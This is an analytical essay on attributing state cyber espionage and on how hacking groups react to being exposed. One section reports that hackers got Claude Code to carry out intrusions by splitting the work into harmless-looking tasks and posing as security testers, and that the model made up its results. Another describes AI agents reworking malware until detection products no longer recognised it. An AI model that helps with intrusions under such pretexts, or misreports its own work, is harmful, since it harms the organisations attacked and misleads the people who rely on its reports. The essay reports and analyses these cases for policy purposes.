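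A security company can do this step alone because it sees inside many customers' networks. An AI lab mostly sees its own network, so it would have to share what it found. Even a company with a large archive can fail at this step, as FireEye did with SolarWinds.

The second step is to link the group to an organisation. This takes evidence about people, such as the Dutch camera footage from Moscow or Xu Yanjun's phone backups, which a company has no lawful way to get. A company can still guess at the organisation from the group's targets and working hours.

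The third step is to show that a government ordered the operation. ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, describes attribution as a series of judgments, the last of which is whether a foreign government had a role in ordering or leading the operation. That last judgment is hard in countries where officials, contractors and criminals work together. According to the Atlantic Council's *Untangling the Russian Web* (2022), the Kremlin doesn't control every operation that comes out of Russia, and Russian hackers have varying degrees of state support and approval. Technical evidence may never settle the matter. EuRepoC's *Glossary*, from a European research project that records cyber incidents, notes that such evidence can show how someone carried out an attack without identifying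 who was responsible, for example when the hackers were for hire.

A headline such as "China hacked the company" runs all three judgments together. Suppose investigators are 95% sure of the group, 90% sure that the group belongs to a particular agency, and 80% sure that the agency ordered this operation (all invented figures). They should then be

$$0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \approx 0.68$$

sure of the headline. A spy inside the agency could let them skip most of the chain, which is one reason governments sometimes sound much surer than their published evidence would justify.

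### What "high confidence" means

Intelligence analysts try to distinguish likelihood, which is how probable something is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the estimate is. For example, you can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* gives a commercial version of the American scale:

- **High:** several good sources agree, there are few gaps or assumptions, deception looks unlikely, and the analysts have considered alternatives.
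- **Moderate:** the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration.
- **Low:** the information is fragmentary, old or from doubtful sources.

Sophos adds that even a high-confidence judgment may be wrong.

American agencies use these confidence levels inconsistently, according to an internal critique written in 2019 and released by ODNI (2024). A 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence but never defined the levels. Most agencies agreed on having three levels but disagreed about the criteria for each. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The critique also found that readers of the assessments were often confused, and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most products.

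Agencies can also differ in how confident they are in the same judgment. In their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American election, the CIA, FBI and NSA all judged that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump's chances, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

### How long it takes

At least some steps in each operation below are dated. ODNI says the first began in July 2015, when Russian intelligence got into the Democratic National Committee's network. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* gives the dates of the accusations that followed.

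| Operation | Detected | Named by a company | Named by a government | From detection to government naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | 2015, by Dutch intelligence | Summer 2016 | 7 October 2016 | 9 to 15 months |
| SolarWinds | Late November 2020 | FireEye found no match | April 2021 | 4 to 5 months |
| Exchange Server | About 6 January 2021 | 2 March 2021 | July 2021 | About 6 months |
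| Intrusions using Claude | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | None at the time | |

Microsoft named Hafnium 55 days after Volexity first noticed the Exchange attacks, and Anthropic took about 59 days to name China in the Claude case. The American government took at least four months longer than Microsoft, but it went further and named the Ministry of State Security.

Every accuser in the table who stated a confidence level was confident or highly confident, probably because agencies and companies with only moderate confidence tend not to accuse anyone publicly. Readers can therefore learn little from the stated level about which public accusations are strong and which are weaker.

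EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which covers a larger set of incidents recorded since 2022, shows a similar pattern. Most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, though some take 50 months or longer. Official and legal attributions are slower than other kinds. Joint accusations by several states are very rare.

The four-month figure probably understates how hard spies are to name. EuRepoC includes attackers who announce their own work, as criminals and activists often do within days. It also records each attribution separately, so an attack that many companies quickly attribute counts more than one that a single agency attributes years later. The formal accusation over SolarWinds came at least a year after the operation began, since customers started receiving the backdoor in March 2020.

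EuRepoC also finds that attribution is getting faster. Some of the speedup may be real, but the slow cases from recent years are still missing from the data, because an operation that began in 2025 can't yet have taken four years to attribute.

Most attributions come from democracies, above all the United States, and most point to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Slovakia accounts for the largest share of attributions from within the EU because one big security company is based there. A state on good terms with Washington may have much less to fear from attribution, as Duqu 2.0 suggests.

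Governments are slow partly because they have to agree with one another. SWP, a German research institute, studied five attacks on the EU, including WannaCry and NotPetya, and found that months or years passed between an incident and sanctions. The EU depended heavily on American and British intelligence to work out who was responsible.

### A forged fingerprint at the Winter Olympics

Intruders can also try to frame someone else. Before the opening ceremony of the February 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the Games' website, according to Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. ITPro's *Kaspersky* reported that people almost immediately blamed groups in North Korea, Russia and China because the malware resembled earlier tools from all three.

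The best clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's development tools leave a hidden record, called the Rich header, in the programs they build, listing the tools and versions used. The part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files had exactly the same header as an earlier Lazarus program, which suggested that both were built on the same system.

Kaspersky checked whether the header matched the rest of the file. The header indicated that the developers had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. But the file referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. A genuine header would have listed the 2010 tools. Somebody had copied this one in from a Lazarus file.

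Then the researchers found a second copy of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning site on 9 February. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. This copy had no 60-minute delay before shutting down the computer, and its header looked genuine. The attackers seem to have built it in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

Kaspersky had noticed the match with Lazarus on 13 February but did not blame the group because the clue seemed "too good to be true". Its researchers published the explanation the following month. One of them, Vitaly Kamluk, said in Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* that attribution is "getting impossible".

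The case doesn't really support that. The forgers fooled some people for a few weeks. They had to make every detail of a file consistent, while the investigators needed to find only one mistake. But exposing the forgery removed a reason to blame Lazarus without showing who the attackers were. That may be enough for a state that wants only to avoid blame and doesn't care who else gets it.

State intruders can also pose as an invented person. During the 2016 election, someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 released stolen Democratic Party documents and said he was an independent Romanian hacker. ODNI judged with high confidence that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was using the name. It mentioned his contradictory statements and press reports that more than one person had talked to journalists as Guccifer 2.0. The rest of the evidence stayed secret, so outsiders largely have to trust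 the agencies, whereas anyone with the Olympic Destroyer file can repeat Kaspersky's test.

### When an AI lab named China

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and alerting victims and the authorities. On 13 November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company called GTG-1002.

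The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. A human operator chose a target, and the group's own framework split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Claude then scanned networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it copied. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

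Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and claiming to have discovered information that was already public. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. People built the framework, which was the hardest part.

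The company's public summary expressed "high confidence" in the attribution, but neither it nor the full report explained why. Klein gave some reasons to CyberScoop:

- The servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers.
- The targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would probably have wanted.
- The operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.
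- They appeared to stop during a Chinese holiday.

Klein said there was more that he couldn't disclose. The overlap in servers is potentially the strongest evidence, but outsiders can't judge it without the addresses. The office hours are weaker evidence, which CyberScoop called circumstantial, though attackers would have to give up real working days to fake them.

Critics quickly noticed that Anthropic's report lacked details. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, which other defenders can search for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* listed these first among the omissions. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained nothing a defender could act on and that existing products already detected the tools it described. A security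 consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that it lacked even an "attribution hint" and rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for going public but wanted to know where the model had failed and how often people had stepped in.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with. That helps those organisations defend themselves, and some of them could test the link to China against their own data, but it doesn't help anyone else judge whether the link is real. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, which ended by recommending AI for defence. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per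 second".

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that other critics thought AI agents couldn't yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. That objection is undercut by Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reports the same way of working in every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. The complaint about evidence still stands. China's Foreign Ministry responded to the 2025 accusation by saying that China doesn't support hacking, and readers who have only the public report have little besides Anthropic's word to weigh against that denial.

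Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could run one privately and unobserved. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. But the hackers disguised their work as a security test, which they didn't need to do if they wanted attention. They may have wanted a very good model and not minded losing access to it. They relied mostly on free, public tools, so when they were exposed they lost some accounts and a framework rather than a stock of secret exploits.

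The operators revealed more to Anthropic than they would have to an ordinary victim, which sees only what an intruder does on its own network. Anthropic could see their instructions, their schedule and their work against many targets at once, which is closer to the view the Dutch had in Moscow.

### Whether AI-written tools hide the author

Investigators used to treat a very sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible, because criminals and activists can now run campaigns that until recently needed a skilled team.

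Its best example of a state group using AI to avoid detection is a Russian operation against Ukrainian and European governments and drone manufacturers. The hackers had AI agents check whether security products recognised their malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the code until none did. A defender who publishes a detection rule may therefore put a tool out of use for hours instead of months. The same method could in principle erase the reused code that let Kaspersky recognise Duqu 2.0.

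A calculation shows how much a weaker clue matters. Suppose investigators start with a 30% suspicion of one group, then find code that is 20 times as likely to turn up if that group is guilty as if it isn't. Their suspicion rises to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 20}{0.3 \times 20 + 0.7} \approx 0.90.$$

If AI lets many other groups produce similar code, so that the clue is only twice as likely under guilt, the suspicion rises to just 46%. (All these figures are invented.)

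Anthropic still found that its evidence was consistent with public reports linking the Russian hackers to Midnight Blizzard, the SVR group that had broken into Microsoft. The clues were a Russian-speaking operator nicknamed "JackPoterz", the group's methods and its choice of targets. Microsoft had described one of those methods, hijacking hotel Wi-Fi, two months earlier. This time Anthropic named the malware and included indicators of compromise.

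People using AI still make mistakes that the model doesn't correct. A French-speaking criminal in the same report used AI to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords, but exposed the address of his own server. The evidence so far suggests that AI weakens clues in the code more than clues about what the attackers want and who they are. But most of that evidence comes from one company watching people use its models. A state that runs a model on its own computers leaves no record with that company, and the most careful users of AI may not have been caught.

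### What an attacker can expect

EuRepoC finds that the vast majority of the incidents it records are eventually attributed. A spy agency planning a theft faces a lower chance of being named, because an incident has to be discovered before anyone can record it. If the agency expects a 40% chance of discovery and an 80% chance of being named after that (invented figures again), its overall chance of being named is 32%. Large operations are more likely to be discovered than a theft from a single lab, because each additional victim is another chance to be noticed.

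The agency can also expect several months to pass before a government accuses it. If a government took as long to attribute a theft of model weights as it did to attribute the Exchange hack, the agency could have used the model for half a year by then, and perhaps trained a successor with its help.

Finally, the accusation may come without much proof. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that only some official statements mention evidence and few give a level of confidence. ODNI explains that publishing the full basis for a judgment would expose its sources. Criminal charges usually give outsiders more to examine, but they come late. The accused government can therefore easily deny everything, though its denial may matter little if the victim's government is convinced.

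A lab can reduce doubt about who broke in by quickly giving the intruders' server addresses and malware to companies that can compare them with other cases. It can then publish enough evidence for outsiders to repeat the analysis, as Kaspersky did with the Olympic Destroyer malware.

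## What states did after they were exposed

A government that faces an accusation months after a break-in, often without published proof, can simply carry on. People say that exposure "deterred" a group of hackers when the group may have done any of four things:

- It stopped, and the state gave up that kind of spying.
- It paused, and came back weeks or months later.
- It moved to another target.
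- It changed its tools and kept attacking the same targets.

For the first few weeks, all four can look the same from outside, because investigators recognise hackers by their tools and servers, which are no longer active. The differences matter to the victim. An AI lab benefits if a spy moves on to a rival lab, but if both labs are in the same country, that country may be no better off.

### The army unit that Mandiant exposed

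On 19 February 2013 the American security company Mandiant linked a group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced that the company had traced the group's spying on 141 victims back to 2006. Mandiant also released 3,000 technical indicators that defenders could use to find the group.

*The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations*, a 2020 paper by graduate students at Columbia SIPA, traces what APT1 did after it was exposed. Within a day, someone in the group had changed the registration details of several of its internet domains. Its intrusions stopped for 33 days and took 153 days to return to their usual level. In the meantime, the group abandoned many of its servers and began building new tools, which was a lot of work because it relied heavily on its own malware.

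APT1 could still use some of its domains after Mandiant's report. In March 2014, another security company found it using domains that Mandiant and others had already exposed, some as early as 2011. An exposed domain still works against any victim that hasn't blocked it.

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with hacking for commercial secrets. After that, nobody publicly reported activity they could recognise as APT1's. Columbia SIPA thinks it very unlikely that China disbanded such a team. China had other mature hacking units, and APT1's victims came from so many industries that those units could have taken them over without attracting notice.

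### The fall in Chinese intrusions

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would not hack to steal intellectual property for economic gain, or knowingly support anyone who did. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined whether Chinese hacking had changed. The company, which by then owned Mandiant, reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 networks that these groups broke into between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them American. The data came from FireEye's own investigations, monitoring service and products, so it saw the most break-ins where it had the most customers.

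FireEye counted more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). An intrusion that lasted a year presumably appears in twelve of the monthly counts, so the fall could mean fewer break-ins, quicker evictions or both. The counts for the last few months are probably also too low. Mandiant had found that APT1 stayed in a network for 356 days on average. If other groups were similar, many of the intruders active in May 2016 would still have been undetected when FireEye published its count in June.

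The start of the decline is better evidence, because FireEye had two years to find what it had missed. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. A further drop came just before Xi's visit to the United States, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers believed China was keeping its promise. They may have been right, but the promise can't explain a decline that began before it was made.

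The indictments of May 2014 fit the timing much better, as do two changes inside China. Xi was centralising the army's hacking units, and a campaign against corruption was making it riskier for military hackers to steal for money on the side. Either change could have reduced the number of intrusions even if China didn't care about American accusations. FireEye credits a mixture of these causes, but they overlapped, so we can't separate their effects using its count of intrusions.

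The company's descriptions of individual groups are more revealing:

- One group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States for two years without changing its tools or servers.
- Another developed replacements after a report exposed one of its favourite tools in late 2014, but kept using some of the exposed ones.
- A third seems to have stopped attacking American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan. It still broke into American servers, presumably to launch its attacks from them.
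- A fourth broke into an American software company in 2012, returned in 2014 to collect files on navigation projects, and was back looking at the same project in early 2016.

This doesn't look like the result of a single order from Beijing, and FireEye found no evidence of a coordinated shift. The last case also shows a gap in the agreement, which didn't cover theft for national security. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, as do model weights, so a state that stole weights could say it wanted them for national security.

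### The spying that moved to other organisations

After the army's reforms, its hackers focused more on military targets, while political and economic spying shifted to the Ministry of State Security, according to research that Columbia SIPA cites. APT10, a group with suspected ties to the ministry, had begun a large campaign in 2014, the year APT1 disappeared. It broke into companies that manage other companies' computer systems and used their access to reach those companies' clients, including finance, biotechnology and electronics firms. The campaign continued well after the 2015 agreement.

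In April 2017 the consultancy PwC and the defence company BAE Systems exposed this campaign in the report *Operation Cloud Hopper*. PwC had warned the victims in advance so that they could all remove the hackers at the same time. The disruption lasted only about seven weeks by one of Columbia SIPA's estimates and eight to ten by another. APT10 seems to have left the management companies alone for longer, until November 2017. American prosecutors charged two of its suspected members in December 2018, and no further recognisable APT10 activity had been found by April 2020, when the study ended. But in 2021 the White House blamed hackers affiliated with the same ministry for the Exchange attacks.

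The Chinese group Volt Typhoon built another hacking network after an American crackdown, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*. New research traced a three-year operation against government, defence and critical infrastructure networks, and sources said it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. The crackdown may have deprived the group of servers and slowed it down, but the group did not give up.

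Salt Typhoon broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior American officials. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how T-Mobile, another victim, removed the group from its network. Its security staff searched for suspicious activity for months in 2024. When they found a compromised system in a data centre near Seattle, the head of security and three colleagues cut its cable. They had caught the intrusion early, and T-Mobile largely escaped a wider breach.

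In August 2026 a bipartisan House report linked Salt Typhoon to three Chinese state telecom companies. American regulators had pushed the companies out of the US market, but the companies had kept equipment and network connections there, according to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026). *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Chinese experts replied that the accusations had no factual basis and misunderstood how global communications work, according to *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026). They have a point about the routes, since internet traffic crosses many companies' networks and a carrier need not know what it is carrying. But the equipment left in place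 suggests that banning a company doesn't by itself remove its access.

Neither campaign clearly broke the 2015 agreement, which concerned commercial secrets. If the agreement did reduce hacking to steal those secrets, it left China free to do more hacking of other kinds.

### Russian military intelligence after the indictment

In July 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the hacking of the 2016 election. APT28, a GRU hacking group, went quiet, then attacked several think tanks late that year. The pause may have been very short, since by September researchers had found the group using LoJax, malware that hides in a computer's startup firmware and can survive a shutdown. In 2019 the group scanned the internet for vulnerable mail servers and tried to steal the passwords of employees at Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company.

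Columbia SIPA doubts that exposure hinders APT28 much. Its developers build malware in a flexible framework and change it often, so a published report mostly prompts changes they would have made anyway. They also have no reason to fear prosecution in Russia. The SVR's hackers also kept hacking after SolarWinds, and in earlier campaigns they had put messages in their malware taunting American investigators.

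Some experts the students interviewed thought the two countries differed because China wants foreign investment and dislikes looking as if it has lost control, while Russia may enjoy the reputation that comes with being blamed. These explanations are plausible, but they come partly from anonymous interviews and are easy to fit to events afterwards.

The table gives the pauses that Columbia SIPA found, along with one in Iran.

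| Group | What exposed it | Gap in its known activity | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT1 | Mandiant's report, February 2013 | 33 days, with normal activity after 153 | Paused and changed tools |
| APT1 | American charges, May 2014 | Never recognised again | The group stopped, and others took over its work |
| APT10 | A report on its main malware, August 2013 | Several months | Paused and changed tools |
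| APT10 | *Operation Cloud Hopper*, April 2017 | Seven to ten weeks | Paused and changed tools |
| APT10 | American charges, December 2018 | At least 16 months | The group stopped, and others took over its work |
| APT34 (Iran) | A leak of its tools and members' identities | Eight to ten weeks | Paused |
| APT28 | American charges, July 2018 | A few months at most | Paused |

A well-prepared exposure typically seems to delay attackers by seven to ten weeks. Ordinary reports delay them less. From around 2014, groups such as APT10 developed new tools continuously instead of waiting for the old ones to be exposed, and most later reports hardly slowed them down. NSO similarly had a new WhatsApp exploit ready soon after losing the previous one.

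### Burning an adversary's tools on purpose

Governments can also expose an adversary's malware before it has done much damage at home. In 2018 the Cyber National Mission Force, part of the US military's Cyber Command, sent teams to search the networks of Ukraine, Montenegro and North Macedonia, with those countries' agreement. The teams brought back malware they hadn't seen before. The force's commander, Timothy Haugh, wanted to show the public some of this work before the American midterm elections, according to The Record's *As Cyber Command evolves, its novel malware alert system fades away*. An aide suggested publishing the malware online and announcing it on Twitter.

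U.S. Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force posted its first malware sample to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning site, on 5 November, the day before the midterm elections, according to *New CNMF initiative shares malware samples with cybersecurity industry* (2018). Antivirus companies collect files from the site and update their products to recognise them, so one upload can protect a very large number of computers. Later releases included North Korean malware, which the force once announced on Valentine's Day with a picture of candy hearts.

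Internal documents that Vice obtained through a freedom of information request confirm that this was meant to "impose cost" on the hackers as well as to protect against them. Cyber Command blacked out most of the section on results but left in the Twitter account's follower count of 11,500, which is not evidence of harm to anyone's operations. Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, warned that the United States was "practically asking for its adversaries to reciprocate in kind".

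By 2024 the force had not published a malware sample on VirusTotal for almost two years, though its teams had found more than 90 samples on 22 missions in 2023. It was privately sharing most of what it found with more than 60 partners. Private sharing can include more detail, and it may leave the hackers unaware that their malware no longer works. But the public then has to rely on the military's account of what the programme achieves.

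### What exposure is supposed to achieve

Governments name attackers for several reasons, and Egloff and Smeets (2021) argue in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that nobody can judge whether it worked without knowing which reason applied. A government may want to deter the attacker, establish what behaviour is unacceptable or get allies to act together, or an intelligence agency may want to justify its budget. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, gave a more practical reason: network administrators have more flaws to fix than they have time for, and they fix a flaw sooner when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it.

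Exposure can also help the defender's own spies. A government might publish the methods it finds hardest to detect, so that the hackers switch to methods it can watch more easily. Egloff and Smeets call this advanced tradecraft, because it requires the government to know its blind spots. They also think a government gains more from exposing unknown, expensive tools than ones anybody can download.

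Supporters of deterrence by punishment think that hackers will hold back if the consequences are bad enough. The Dutch government took this view in its 2018 cyber strategy, arguing that a state facing public blame will calculate differently from one that can act anonymously. The best evidence for this view is the two Chinese groups that disappeared after criminal charges, but it is weak evidence if their staff went to work elsewhere. Charges may frighten contractors more than officers, because contractors are more likely to want to travel and do business abroad, where they can be arrested. Italian police arrested one contractor, Xu Zewei, over the Exchange attacks while he was on holiday.

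Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett defend a different approach, persistent engagement, which the US military adopted in 2018. They argue that states' networks are so interconnected that their hackers are always in contact with one another, so waiting to punish each attack is too slow. American forces should operate continuously in the networks that adversaries use, disrupt them there, and make them spend time on repairs. They expect each side to learn gradually from the other's reactions what it will tolerate, without a signed agreement. They measure success by the friction adversaries face, so a group that pauses for eight weeks and returns counts as a partial success.

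Iran's APT34 gives a rough idea of how much friction public reports create. Security companies and others published more than 25 major reports on it between 2016 and early 2020, and only the leak in the table notably halted it. Nine weeks out of about four years is

$$\frac{63\ \text{days}}{1461\ \text{days}} \approx 4\%$$

of its working time. The reports also forced the group to keep updating its malware and servers, a cost that outsiders can't measure. Military operations might do more damage than reports do. To keep a group out of action for half the year, though, the United States would need to cause a nine-week halt about three times a year, and the group would probably get faster at recovering.

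Sceptics think that exposure changes how states hack much more than whether they do. Columbia SIPA concluded that if the disclosures it studied were meant to deter, they "unequivocally failed", and that they may have made the hackers more resilient. An analyst quoted in Lemos's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* thought that making attackers rebuild was still worthwhile but had less effect than it used to. The Internet Society found that a few groups, including APT28 and the SVR's hackers, accounted for a significant share of state-linked attacks between 2014 and 2023. Researchers repeatedly exposed both groups during those years.

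Hackers are also leaving defenders less to expose. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that many state-linked groups hide their traffic in major cloud platforms and other services that are hard to shut down, and that many rent or share malware. Such groups lose little when someone publishes their tools.

The evidence on individual groups favours the sceptics. Persistent engagement is harder to judge, because the US military keeps most of its results secret. The case for punishment depends largely on operations that states decided not to launch.

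### The operations that never happened

An operation that a state cancels for fear of exposure leaves no record. Suppose a state would launch $N$ operations if it had nothing to fear, fear prevents a share $a$ of them, and investigators find a share $q$ of the rest. They then see

$$N(1-a)q$$

operations, and can't work out $a$ from that number alone. The monthly count of Chinese intrusions fell from about 70 to about five, a factor of 14. If investigators were as good at finding them as before and nothing else had changed, fear had prevented 13 out of every 14. But if the hackers had become so stealthy that investigators found only a seventh of the share they used to, the number of operations had merely halved. If investigators found a fourteenth, it hadn't fallen at all.

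Columbia SIPA's study has a bias in the opposite direction. The students chose well-known groups that many reports had already exposed. A group that gave up after its first exposure would never have become well known, so the sample favours groups that exposure doesn't stop. The study also measured activity through public reports, so a group that switched to new tools and servers could look as if it had stopped. Only someone who could see inside an intelligence service, as the Dutch could in Moscow, might learn of a plan that its officers dropped.
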